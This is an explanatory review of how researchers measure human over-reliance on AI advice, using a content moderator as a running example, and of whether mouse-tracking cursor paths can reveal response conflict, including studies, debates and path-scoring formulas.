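# Mouse-tracking as a measure of human reliance on AI advice

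## Over-reliance on AI advice and how it is measured now

Mouse-tracking is a method from experimental psychology in which a computer records the cursor's position many times a second while a person moves it to one of the answers on a screen. Psychologists read bends in the path as signs that the rejected answer was competing with the chosen one. Because the method needs only an ordinary mouse, it might be a practical way to tell whether a person reviewing an AI system's output is judging it or accepting it without scrutiny, which other methods do badly or expensively. How useful it would be depends partly on what counts as accepting output without scrutiny and how well researchers can already measure that.

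Suppose a content moderator at a social media company sees a post alongside an AI classifier's verdict, "remove". She reads some or all of the post and clicks either "publish" or "remove". This is an oversight task, in which a person checks an AI's output or proposed action and accepts, changes or rejects it. If she clicks "remove" and the post was a harmless joke that the classifier mistook for a threat, the log will contain an item on which she and the AI agreed and were both wrong. The log doesn't record why she clicked "remove", but four terms help distinguish the possible reasons.

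She may trust the classifier. Trust is an attitude. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, take the most widely accepted definition from the human-factors researchers Lee and See: a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals. Reliance is behaviour: she lets the AI's advice determine her decision. The two can come apart, as Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, point out, since a person can trust a system in general and still overrule it on a case she feels sure about. (It works the other way round too. A moderator with 400 posts left in her shift may follow a classifier she thinks little of.)

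Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice when the person could have found the error. If the joke depended on slang that no moderator could be expected to know, her click was a mistake but not over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It is one cause of over-reliance, but it can also occur when the AI is right and no harm results.

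### Why agreement is not enough

The obvious measure of over-reliance is how often the moderator goes along with the AI's wrong verdicts. This can overstate over-reliance, because posts that fool a classifier may well fool people too, and she might have clicked "remove" without the AI's advice.

An experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much counting every agreement with a wrong AI prediction can overstate over-reliance. Eighty-six people recruited online judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one part of the experiment, they answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and 25.58% of their answers on the items the AI got wrong already matched its prediction. In another part, they saw the prediction beside the photographs from the start, and they agreed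 with about 28% of the wrong predictions (2.12% of all decisions, when 7.5% of predictions were wrong). Participants would probably have made nearly all of these errors without the AI. The difference of about three points is imprecise because each block of 40 pairs held only three wrong predictions, but the problem with counting agreement as over-reliance doesn't depend on its exact size.

A good measure of over-reliance needs an unaided baseline, an estimate of what the same person would have decided on comparable items without the AI. Existing measures differ mainly in how they estimate this baseline or work without one.

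### Asking people

Questionnaires are easy to run. The person works through the task and then rates statements such as "I believe in the system". That statement comes from a five-item trust scale that Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) gave to 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Trust on this scale explained 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. The relationship is real but far too weak to identify the people who over-rely.

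Asking people about their trust more often seems to help. Srinivasan and Thomason had participants rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors in their study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. However, these doctors learned the right answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record. A moderator seldom gets such feedback, and she would not welcome a rating scale after every post. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from features of the interaction alone but could not do so accurately, which is a reason for caution about inferring attitudes from log files.

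Other results are mixed on whether people's attitudes to AI predict their reliance on it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a false AI classification of patients swayed most of the physicians, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, prior attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. Questionnaires evidently measure something relevant, but they don't measure over-reliance on a particular item, which is what an employer or regulator would want to know about.

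### Comparing answers before and after the advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Researchers can calculate it from the log alone, but it has the defect already described. The usual fix is to ask people for an answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after.

When people answer each item both before and after seeing the AI's answer, researchers can compute a switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose the moderator judges 100 posts on her own and then sees the classifier's verdicts. She disagrees with the classifier on 20 posts and changes to its verdict on 5 of them, so her switch rate is 25%. If she changes nothing else, her agreement rate is 85%, but 80 of those 85 points come from posts on which she and the classifier already agreed. To measure over-reliance,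 Srinivasan and Thomason count only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. This measure is cleaner, but it leaves very few items to count when the AI is usually right.

For numerical judgements the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used the weight of advice to measure reliance. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw a figure that supposedly came from an algorithm or from a crowd of 5,000 people, and guessed again. If someone first guesses 200, sees the advice 300 and settles on 250, the weight of advice is (250 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 200, 1 if she had adopted 300, and −0.2 if she had moved away to 180.

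Note that the true number of people appears nowhere in the formula. If the photograph shows 300 people, her move was an improvement. If it shows 150, she went from 50 too many to 100 too many, and she still scores 0.5. This isn't a contrived case: in their third experiment Bogert and colleagues doubled the true figure for half of the advice. (Participants did give the doubled figures less weight, by about 0.14 when the source was the algorithm. One needs the right answers to see that.)

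The weight of advice also loses its main advantage when there are only two answers, because the moderator can't move halfway from "publish" to "remove". On posts where she first disagreed with the classifier, her weight of advice is 1 if she switches and 0 if she doesn't, so the average is the switch rate. On posts where she agreed from the start, the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined.

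A more serious difficulty is that asking for a first answer changes the task. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. If it holds generally, measuring over-reliance this way reduces it. Results from face matching are mixed. When Kokje and colleagues made participants answer first, and showed the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 2.12% to 0.9% of all decisions. But participants whose wrong first answer matched the AI's received no warning. Including those cases, 2.82% of decisions matched a wrong prediction, more than when the prediction was shown from the start. Whether answering first reduces or increases errors of this kind, a moderator who must decide before seeing the AI's verdict is doing a different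 task from one who sees the content and the verdict together.

Researchers can avoid asking each person for an answer before the advice by using other people as the baseline. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this method for data with a control group that worked without AI. Suppose the classifier recommends removing a post. Of 100 moderators who do not see its verdict, 60 publish the post; of another 100 who do see it, 30 publish. The advice has reduced the number who publish by 30 out of a possible 60, which gives an acceptance rate of 0.5 for that post. This rate describes a group's response to a post, so it cannot show whether a particular moderator let the classifier decide.

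### Planting mistakes

Another approach is to plant known errors among the AI's outputs and report the share that the reviewer accepts. This measures what people worry about, which is reviewers accepting wrong advice. It also ensures that the right answer to each planted item is known, which is often not the case in content moderation. The drawback is that reviewers have to handle faked items.

People who accept an AI's error may be doing so for reasons other than deference to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. They also suggested a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong because the fair grade was either 8 or 2. Some teachers were told that the suggestion came from an AI, others that it came from a colleague. When it was too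 harsh, teachers' grades were about 1.6 points from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label. After controlling for teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened the gap by 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no reliable difference. Without the colleague group, the researchers would have attributed the whole 1.6 points to AI, although most of that error also appeared with a human adviser. No group graded without a suggestion, so we can't tell how far off these teachers would have been without one.

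Effort is another confounder. In *Bias in the Loop*, people accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging an error also meant typing in the correct value. Some may have noticed the error but accepted it to avoid the extra typing.

Another class of measures uses eye-trackers and sensors for signals such as heart rate. These devices collect data while a person is deciding, but they require equipment at every desk.

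### How large the effect is among professionals

The estimates differ a great deal, and the differences seem to have something to do with the designs.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the larger figures on over-reliance, from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and checking AI output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The model is now old, but that hardly matters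 because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. A more important limitation is that no group was assigned to work without AI. The trial therefore compared bad advice with good advice, and part of the 14-point difference reflects help the first group didn't get rather than harm from the errors.

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found still larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

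In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on five of them. The dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 625 (56%) of the 1,115 cases where the advice was wrong. In 543 of those 625 cases, they had already been wrong before they saw the advice (or undecided, since the scoring counted the middle of the slider as wrong). The advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 82, which is 14% of the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first. The bigger failure was not using correct advice, since dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases.

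Campagner and colleagues found much the same imbalance when they pooled four studies of medical diagnosis, with about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians (the samples they list add up to 314). In all four, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The researchers measured agreement and switching, and also calculated two odds ratios. The automation bias ratio compares how often clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The self-anchoring ratio compares how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis after correct advice with how often they changed it. A value below 1 means that the harmful outcome was less common than the alternative.

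| Study in Campagner and colleagues | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Switched to the AI's answer, share of all advice | Automation-bias ratio | Self-anchoring ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
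| All four | | 79% | 7% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI 79% of the time, but they had switched to its answer in only 7% of cases. Most of the decisions in the pooled row, about 12,000, come from endoscopy, and the X-ray row is based on seven people who each looked at 12 images. Still, in all four studies, clinicians who had made a correct diagnosis and then received wrong advice kept their diagnosis at least as often as they changed it.

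One reading is that professionals who have already committed to an answer are hard to sway, whether the advice is right or wrong, and that the larger effects come from settings where nobody has to commit first. The studies differ in too many other ways (profession, difficulty, how plausible the errors were) for anyone to be sure. If true, this would be awkward, because the designs that best isolate the AI's influence on a single decision would be the ones that least resemble the moderator's job, where the AI's verdict is on the screen from the start.

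### What a cursor measure would have to add

A useful new measure would assess reliance during each decision, without requiring an initial answer or special hardware. It would also have to distinguish a moderator who checked the post and agreed from one who agreed without checking, because both make the same click. Cursor recording meets the practical requirements, but it is much less clear whether it can distinguish these two cases.

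In the standard mouse-tracking task, two answer buttons sit in the top left and top right corners of the screen, and a start button sits at the bottom, midway between them. For each item, the participant clicks the start button, the item appears, and she moves the cursor to one of the answers and clicks it. Because every movement begins at the same point and the two answers are equally far from it, the researcher can compare each path with the straight line from the start to the chosen button and see whether it strayed towards the other one. In the moderator's version, "publish" would be in one corner and "remove" in the other, and the post and the classifier's verdict would appear after she clicks start. If she removes the harmless joke, the log records her answer and the time it took, as before, and also the cursor's path.

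## How a decision can show in the path of the hand

The moderator's cursor path can reveal something about her decision only if she starts moving before she has finished deciding. If she always decided first, the path would show little more than how well she steers a mouse. The case for mouse-tracking therefore depends on a claim about how unfinished decisions affect movement, and psychologists have debated that claim since at least 2009.

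### Two answers and one hand

Suppose the post is the harmless joke from before, which looks like a threat at first glance. Its violent words favour "remove", and its tone, which she picks up a moment later, favours "publish". According to the continuous account, her brain starts planning a movement while both answers are still half-formed, so she is in effect preparing two movements at once, one to each top corner. The movement she makes is an average of the two, weighted by how strong each answer is at that moment. While the answers are level, the cursor heads straight up the middle of the screen. As "publish" pulls ahead, the cursor bends towards its corner. The path is nearly straight on an easy post, because one answer pulls ahead early. On a hard post the two stay level for longer, so the cursor travels further up the middle before it turns. Psychologists call this competition between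 two answers response conflict.

Spivey, Dale and colleagues (2010), in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*, turned this idea into a small simulation. Time t runs from 0 to 100, and the chosen answer has a weight w that climbs from about 0.5 to nearly 1:

w = 0.5 + 1 / (2 + e^(−(t − 80)/k))

cursor position = w × (position on a direct reach to the chosen answer) + (1 − w) × (position on a direct reach to the rival)

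The constant k, which is 12 for an easy choice and 6 for a hard one, controls how early w begins to climb. At step 60, w is 0.64 in the easy case and 0.53 in the hard case. Because the two buttons are mirror images, the rival's share cancels an equal amount of sideways movement, so the cursor is 27% as far to the side as on a direct reach in the easy case and only 7% in the hard one. By step 80, w is the same in both cases. In this simulation, then, the path bends more in the hard case because the rival answer keeps its influence for longer, not because it is stronger at its peak.

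*Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task* (Lins and Schöner, 2019) reviews much of the independent evidence that people and monkeys plan several movements at once. People who had to start moving almost as soon as a cue showed them where to go set off in roughly the average direction of all the possible targets. With more time, they set off in a direction closer to that of the correct target. Similarly, in recordings from the movement-planning areas of monkeys' brains, activity covered the whole range of possible directions while the monkey knew only roughly where it would have to reach, then narrowed to the direction of the target.

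However, people averaged in this way only when the targets were close together. When the targets lay in very different directions, people who had to start early headed for one target or the other, and rarely for the space between them. Similarly, when a monkey was waiting to reach in one of two opposite directions, its neural activity had two separate peaks. It isn't obvious whether two buttons in opposite corners of a screen are more like targets that are close together or targets in very different directions.

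### The candle and the candy

The best-known evidence for the continuous account comes from studies of speech, where an experimenter can control when two answers compete. Someone who has heard only "cand-" can't yet know whether the word will be "candle" or "candy". Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005) used this ambiguity in an experiment with 42 Cornell University students, reported in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*. On each of 32 trials, the student clicked start and saw two pictures in place of the answer buttons. Half a second later, a recorded voice named one of them. The two names began with the same sounds on some trials (candle and candy) and with different sounds on others (candle and jacket).

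In pilot runs, the voice started as soon as the pictures appeared, and some students waited for the whole word before they moved. With the half-second delay, students usually started moving straight up the screen before the voice began, by about 155 ms on average, so the hand was already in motion when they heard the word.

When the names were similar, students clicked the wrong picture on 8.9% of trials, against 2.5% when the names were different. On correct trials, students started moving at about the same time in both conditions, but with similar names their movements took longer (1,477 ms against 1,360 ms) and covered more distance (30.4 cm against 26.7 cm). On average, the cursor became reliably closer to the right picture than to the wrong one 43% of the way through the movement when the names were different, but only 76% of the way through when they were similar. When the target was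 the candle, for example, the picture of candy seemed to delay the cursor's approach to it.

The average path could curve gently even if no single movement did. Students might have gone straight to the candle on most trials but, on a few, headed for the candy, noticed their mistake and turned round. To check, Spivey and colleagues measured the area between each path and a straight line, for 611 trials with similar names and 606 with different names. A mixture of direct paths and detours should produce two humps in the distribution of areas, but they found only one. On a standard index where values above 0.555 suggest more than one hump, the two conditions scored 0.381 and 0.366. The researchers concluded that the candy had bent the path of every movement slightly towards it.

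### The same curve from two separate movements

van der Wel, Eder and colleagues (2009), in *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks*, accepted the curves and disputed the explanation. They simulated a listener who recognises the word in a single step and sends nothing to the hand until then, and the simulated paths were still curved.

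When a person changes target in the middle of a reach, the new movement is added to what remains of the old one, so the hand doesn't stop and start again. Earlier research on motor control supported this. In the candle experiment, the old movement goes straight up and the new one goes towards the candle, and their sum is a smooth curve. If the listener needs longer to recognise "candle" when there is a candy on the screen, the new movement starts later and the path bends later. The simulation therefore reproduces the pattern in the students' average paths without any pull towards the candy.

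If the continuous account is right, a late bend towards "remove" in a moderator's cursor path means that she considered publishing the post for a while. If the discrete account is right, the bend may mean only that she decided late. She might have been a slow reader who never considered publishing it, and her response time would have given the same information.

In their 2010 reply, Spivey and colleagues pointed to results that the rival simulation couldn't produce. One came from an experiment in which people sorted animals into classes. For animals such as whales, which are mammals but look like fish, people's cursors were already aiming less directly at the right answer in the first two recorded positions. An opening movement that goes straight up regardless of the answers can't show such a difference. (In the candle experiment, the same early difference appeared only for movements to the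 right.) Another result came from a version of the candle task with three pictures: a goat at the top centre, a ghost on one side and a pickle on the other. Both movements in the rival simulation would go straight up to the goat, but people's paths bent towards the ghost.

These results are strong evidence that the answer a person rejects can still affect the hand's movement, but it is less clear how. If people occasionally headed straight for the ghost and then corrected themselves, the average path would bend towards the ghost too.

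Spivey and colleagues accepted that people sometimes move in this way. In one experiment, people had to click a green square, and on a few trials a different square turned green after they had started moving. About 90% of the paths on those trials had a sharp corner, as one would expect from two separate commands to the hand. The researchers suggested that sudden changes of mind might also be common in decision-making. This matters for oversight tasks, because judging whether a post is a threat is more like making a decision than like recognising a spoken word.

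### What an average path can hide

Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, examined individual paths to find out how people move on individual trials. They used data from a repeat of the animal experiment, in which 60 people sorted 19 animals. They compared each path that ended on the correct answer with five template shapes and assigned it to the closest one. A straight path goes directly to the chosen answer, and a curved path bows somewhat towards the other answer. The remaining three templates are change-of-mind paths. In a continuous change of mind, the cursor drifts towards the wrong answer and swings smoothly round to the right one. In a discrete change of mind, it goes straight to the wrong answer and then straight across to the right one. In a double change of mind, it starts towards the right answer, switches to the wrong one and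 comes back.

| Path type in Wulff and colleagues | Typical animals (744 paths) | Atypical animals (320 paths) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 68% | 52% |
| Curved | 16% | 12% |
| Continuous change of mind | 7% | 12% |
| Discrete change of mind | 7% | 18% |
| Double change of mind | 2% | 8% |

The big increase for atypical animals was in changes of mind, whose three types together rose from 16% of paths to 37%. Curved paths became slightly less common, though we would expect more of them if atypical animals had put a mild pull on every movement. About half of the paths for atypical animals were straight, even though these were the hard items. A weak pull on every path could still be present, since a path that bends very slightly would count as straight, but it can't be the main reason the two average paths differ.

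The single hump in the candle experiment is weaker evidence for a universal pull than it seemed in 2005. Wulff and colleagues recommend caution with tests for two humps, because paths often come in more than two types, and the types in between can fill the gap. The two tasks may also produce different movements, since the students in the candle experiment were already moving when the word began, whereas in the animal task the animal's name appeared as soon as people clicked the start button. Some researchers still favour the continuous account, including Tseng and Damian. In *Exploring the impact of stimulus–stimulus and stimulus–response conflicts on computer mouse trajectories* (2023), they found that two different kinds of conflict in a task with arrows both made paths more curved, although more curvature on its own fits either account.

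Sudden switches also occur in a task much closer to content moderation. In *Making decisions about health information on social media*, 59% of paths were direct, 24% ended with an abrupt switch from one answer to the other, and only 14% showed the gradual adjustment that the continuous account predicts.

The cursor could turn abruptly even if the decision was gradual. Wulff and colleagues also found that the cursor slowed down partway along every type of path except the straight one. They take this as a sign that people make a few separate movements and re-aim between them. A gradual shift in opinion might then show in the path only when the person re-aims. So if the moderator's cursor sets off towards "remove" and then turns sharply to "publish", she was probably leaning towards "remove" when she set off, but we can't tell how strongly.

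### Wrong-way starts in twelve experiments

A small share of paths can account for an entire average effect. Tonn, Schaaf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies* by re-analysing 12 published experiments, most from their own research group.

In these experiments, people moved the cursor to a target in the top left or top right corner. When the cursor arrived, an effect appeared on the screen, either above that target or above the opposite one, and people knew in advance which it would be. Their paths were more curved when the effect was going to appear on the opposite side, bending towards that side. The original interpretation was that people keep the expected effect in mind and that it draws the hand towards it throughout the movement.

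Tonn and colleagues tested this with a simple rule. They flipped the paths so that all ended on the right, then removed every path that had strayed left of the starting area. These are wrong-way starts, in which the person sets off for the wrong target and corrects the mistake on the way.

Their main example is an experiment with 20 people. The researchers measured maximum deviation, the largest perpendicular distance between the path and the straight line from start to target. Bends towards the other target counted as positive and bends away from it as negative. Maximum deviation averaged 0.8 pixels when the effect appeared on the same side and 15.6 pixels when it appeared on the opposite side. Wrong-way starts made up 9.8% of movements in the same-side condition and 17.5% in the opposite-side condition. When the researchers removed these movements, the difference in maximum deviation disappeared.

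Some arithmetic shows how so few movements could do this. Suppose that a wrong-way start adds 190 pixels to the maximum deviation, and that the other movements are the same in both conditions. Then the gap between the averages should be

(0.175 − 0.098) × 190 = 0.077 × 190 ≈ 14.6 pixels

and the observed gap was 15.6 − 0.8 = 14.8 pixels. The figure of 190 is an assumption, not a measurement, but it's a plausible one. If the targets are 400 pixels to either side of the start and 600 pixels above it, a cursor that gets 270 pixels up and 50 pixels over to the wrong side is already about 190 pixels off the straight line. The same assumption implies that the direct movements averaged about −18 pixels in both conditions, which means that they bowed slightly outwards.

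Removing the most bent paths shrinks any difference in bending to some degree. But if the expected effect had influenced every movement, the remaining paths should still have differed by roughly the original amount, and they didn't differ reliably. The difference was also unreliable under a much looser rule, which discarded a path only if the cursor travelled more than 40% of the way across to the wrong target. With only 20 people, though, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pixels.

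The same thing happened in 10 of the 12 experiments. In the other two, the gap in maximum deviation shrank but did not disappear, falling from 9.9 pixels to 3.9 in one and from 9.6 to 3.5 in the other. There may therefore be a weak continuous pull whose effect is usually much smaller than that of wrong-way starts.

This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, which was about how people carry out a movement after deciding on it, but much less of one for research on decisions. Tonn and colleagues say that researchers studying unfinished decisions shouldn't remove wrong-way starts, since those are the movements they want to see. If we want to know whether the moderator considered "publish" before she clicked "remove", a path that starts towards "publish" is about the best evidence a cursor could provide.

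Average curvature is still useful. If moderators' paths are more curved on one set of posts than on another, and the layout and the difficulty of steering are the same, they probably experienced more conflict on the first set. But the average doesn't show how that conflict was spread across the posts. An average bend of 15 pixels could come from mild doubt about every post, or from a complete reversal on one post in 13 and no visible doubt about the other 12. These are very different ways of working, and researchers can tell them apart only by looking at the individual paths.

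### What a reader of cursor paths has to assume

Inferring a conflict between answers from a bend in the path requires three assumptions, each of which can be wrong.

**Movement starts before the decision ends.** The candle experiment needed its half-second delay to make this true. In Tonn and colleagues' main example, people could start whenever they liked, and they took 54 ms longer to start moving when the effect was going to appear on the opposite side. With the wrong-way starts removed, the difference was 72 ms, even though the paths no longer differed. These people had evidently dealt with the difficulty before they moved, so it affected their initiation time (the time from the appearance of the item to the first movement) but not the shape of the path. A moderator who keeps her hand still until she has made up her mind about a post will produce the same straight line as one who never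 had any doubts. Pausing halfway has a similar effect, because she can think while the cursor is still.

On average, the pull toward a rival answer seems to grow with that answer's strength, since harder items produce more bending. This relationship is much less certain for a single path. In the animal experiment, a stronger rival mostly made changes of mind more frequent, and many paths were straight regardless. Even in the simulation by Spivey and colleagues, where every path responds to the rival, the size of the bend depends on how long the rival remains active, so a weak, lasting doubt might look much the same as a strong, brief one.

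Hands are imprecise, so people's paths bend to some extent even when there is nothing to decide. Chapman and Ludwig (2025), in *Disentangling decision uncertainty and motor noise in curved movement trajectories*, measured how much this matters for real reaching movements. Five right-handed people each made 600 reaches for wooden blocks, with a warning tone that encouraged them to start within 400 ms. Some trials had one block, and others had two, from which they had to pick up the brighter or the darker one. The single-block reaches showed how much each person's movements varied without a choice, and the researchers then looked for two-block reaches that didn't fit that pattern. Even when the blocks were hard to tell apart, only 8% to 31% of reaches, depending on the person, were clearly better explained by the choice. The rest looked like ordinary variation.

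Five people is a small sample, and moving a mouse isn't the same as reaching for a block. The single-block trials were also mixed in with the others, which may have made them less steady. Chapman and Ludwig recommend repeating the analysis with mouse-tracking. Until someone does, it would be unwise to treat a modest bend in a single cursor path as a sign of doubt.

The effect also depends on the direction of the movement. In the reaching experiment, a hard choice bent leftward movements more than rightward ones. In the candle experiment, by contrast, the difference between the conditions lasted for most of the movement when the target was on the right, but only briefly when it was on the left. Spivey and colleagues suspected that the mechanics of the right arm and the position of the mouse beside the keyboard caused this asymmetry.

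Finally, things on the screen can attract the cursor without being possible answers. Lins and Schöner asked people to move the cursor to one of 12 coloured items, described by a phrase such as "the blue item to the left of the red one". People's cursors strayed towards red items, although the answer had to be blue, presumably because they had to find the red one to work out which blue one was meant. *Lost to translation* describes a similar effect in a task where people judge whether a number is larger or smaller than five. They tend to start towards whichever button the number is next to, then correct course once they have taken in the number. A classifier's verdict printed next to one of the moderator's buttons might draw her cursor in the same way, whether or not she gave the verdict any weight.

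## Recording a cursor path and scoring it

If the moderator takes three seconds to remove a post, the computer records about 300 cursor positions, each with a time. To tell whether this path bent more than the moderator's other paths, a researcher has to reduce those positions to one or two numbers. There is no standard way to do this, and choices that seem like minor technical details can double or halve the score.

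### From raw positions to comparable paths

Most mouse-tracking software records the cursor's position at fixed intervals, often every 10 ms, so a one-second trial gives 101 positions and a two-second trial gives 201. In the animal-sorting data that Wulff and colleagues use as their example, the shortest path has 72 positions and the longest has 2,159.

The researcher then flips the paths so they all end on the same side of the screen, and shifts them so they all begin at (0, 0). Flipping treats a leftward movement as the mirror image of a rightward one. The candle and block experiments suggest this isn't quite true, so the researcher should swap the sides of the two answers between trials or between people. If "remove" were always on the right, an effect of the arm's mechanics could look like an effect of the moderator's decision.

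Paths of different lengths can't be averaged point by point, so researchers usually resample each one to 101 points, equally spaced in time. If a trial lasts T milliseconds, point k (from 0 to 100) falls at time kT/100. Its position comes from a straight line between the recorded positions just before it (x₁ at time t₁) and just after it (x₂ at time t₂):

x(t) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

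The same formula gives y. In a trial of 2,360 ms, for example, point 1 falls at 23.6 ms, so its position is 36% of the way from the one recorded at 20 ms to the one recorded at 30 ms.

Equal time steps work well when people move throughout the trial. But if the moderator reads for eight seconds with her hand still and then moves for one second, 89 of the 101 points will be on the start button and 12 will describe the movement. Any average over the points will then be close to zero, however much the path bends. To study the shape of a path, Wulff and colleagues instead space the points equally along its length, which removes the effect of pauses and speed.

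Before scoring, researchers usually discard some trials. They often drop trials with wrong answers, slow starts (cutoffs range from 300 to 750 ms in the studies Wulff and colleagues list) or slow responses overall (cutoffs range from 2 to 8 seconds). They may also drop paths that wander or loop for no obvious reason, which they mostly identify by eye. Wulff and colleagues suggest flagging paths unusually far from every template shape, a rule that flagged 34 of the 1,064 animal paths.

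These filters suit laboratory tasks in which a wrong answer is probably a lapse of attention. In an oversight task, they would exclude the wrong answers, which we most want to examine, and many other trials, because few moderators can read a post and start moving within 750 ms.

### The scores

The timing scores come from the raw record, since resampling gives a one-second trial and a ten-second trial the same number of points. Movement time is the part of the response time that comes after the initiation time:

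movement time = response time − initiation time

*Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking (EFT)*, a study of choices between present and future rewards, divides up a trial this way. Wulff and colleagues also subtract any pauses after the first movement, so their movement time includes only the time when the cursor is moving.

Most of the spatial scores compare the path with the straight line from the start to the chosen button. Suppose the start is at (0, 0) and the chosen button is on the right, at (a, b). The deviation of any point (x, y) on the path is its perpendicular distance from that line:

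deviation = (a·y − b·x) / √(a² + b²)

It is positive on the rejected answer's side, and maximum deviation is the value furthest from zero, with its sign kept. Path area uses the whole path, by adding up a term for each pair of successive points:

path area = ½ × Σ (xᵢ₊₁·yᵢ − xᵢ·yᵢ₊₁)

Any area on the far side of the line, away from the rejected answer, counts as negative.

A horizontal reversal is a change of direction along the left-right axis. The number of reversals is the number of points at which

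(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) < 0

because the product is negative only when the cursor moved one way before the point and the other way after it. (Some researchers call this a flip and use "reversal" for a crossing of the screen's midline.)

Sample entropy measures how irregular a path is. The researcher takes every stretch of m successive horizontal positions and counts the pairs of stretches that match to within a chosen tolerance. Call this number B. A is the number of those pairs that still match when each stretch is one position longer. Then

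sample entropy = −ln(A / B)

If 100 pairs match and 80 still match one position later, the sample entropy is −ln(0.8) = 0.22. If only 40 still match, it is 0.92. A smooth movement tends to continue as it began, so its entropy is low. *Hands-on false memories* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) had people judge whether they had seen a word before, and used maximum deviation to measure the amount of conflict and sample entropy to measure how the decision developed.

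In this example, the moderator removes a post. After flipping, "remove" is at (1, 1.5) and "publish" is at (−1, 1.5), the coordinates that the popular program MouseTracker uses. The cursor passes through four points on the way. The square root in the deviation formula is √3.25, or about 1.80.

| Position (x, y) | y − 1.5x | Deviation | Area term to the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
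| (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| (−0.3, 0.6) | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| (0.1, 1.0) | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (0.6, 1.3) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1.5), "remove" | 0 | 0 | |

The maximum deviation is 0.58. The area terms add up to 1.20, and the path area is half that, 0.60. The cursor goes left for two steps and then right for three, which makes one reversal. Six points are too few for a meaningful sample entropy. The largest ordinary detour, all the way to "publish" and then straight across to "remove", would have given a maximum deviation of 1.66 and a path area of 1.5. Her scores are about 35% and 40% of those values.

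The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the coordinate system. If the software had put the buttons at a height of 1 instead of 1.5, the same hand movement would have given a maximum deviation of 0.49 and a path area of 0.40.

The scores also overlap a great deal. In the animal data, Wulff and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.99 among four measures of curvature, and an average correlation of 0.50 between those and three measures of complexity, including reversals and sample entropy. An effect on four path scores is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Initiation time had only small negative correlations with the path scores. *Unfolding Visual Lexical Decision in Time* suggests that it could partly measure impulsiveness.

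### Forcing people to change their decisions

Researchers don't normally know when somebody has changed their mind, so it is hard to check whether a path score detects these changes. In *Mouse tracking as a window into decision making*, Maldonado, Dunbar and Chemla (2019) dealt with this by causing the changes. They asked 52 people online to say whether a frame around the screen was red or blue by clicking one of two buttons in the top corners. The frame kept its colour on 64 trials. On the other 24, it changed colour when the cursor was 40%, 70% or 90% of the way up the screen, so anyone already heading for the button for the original colour had to turn round.

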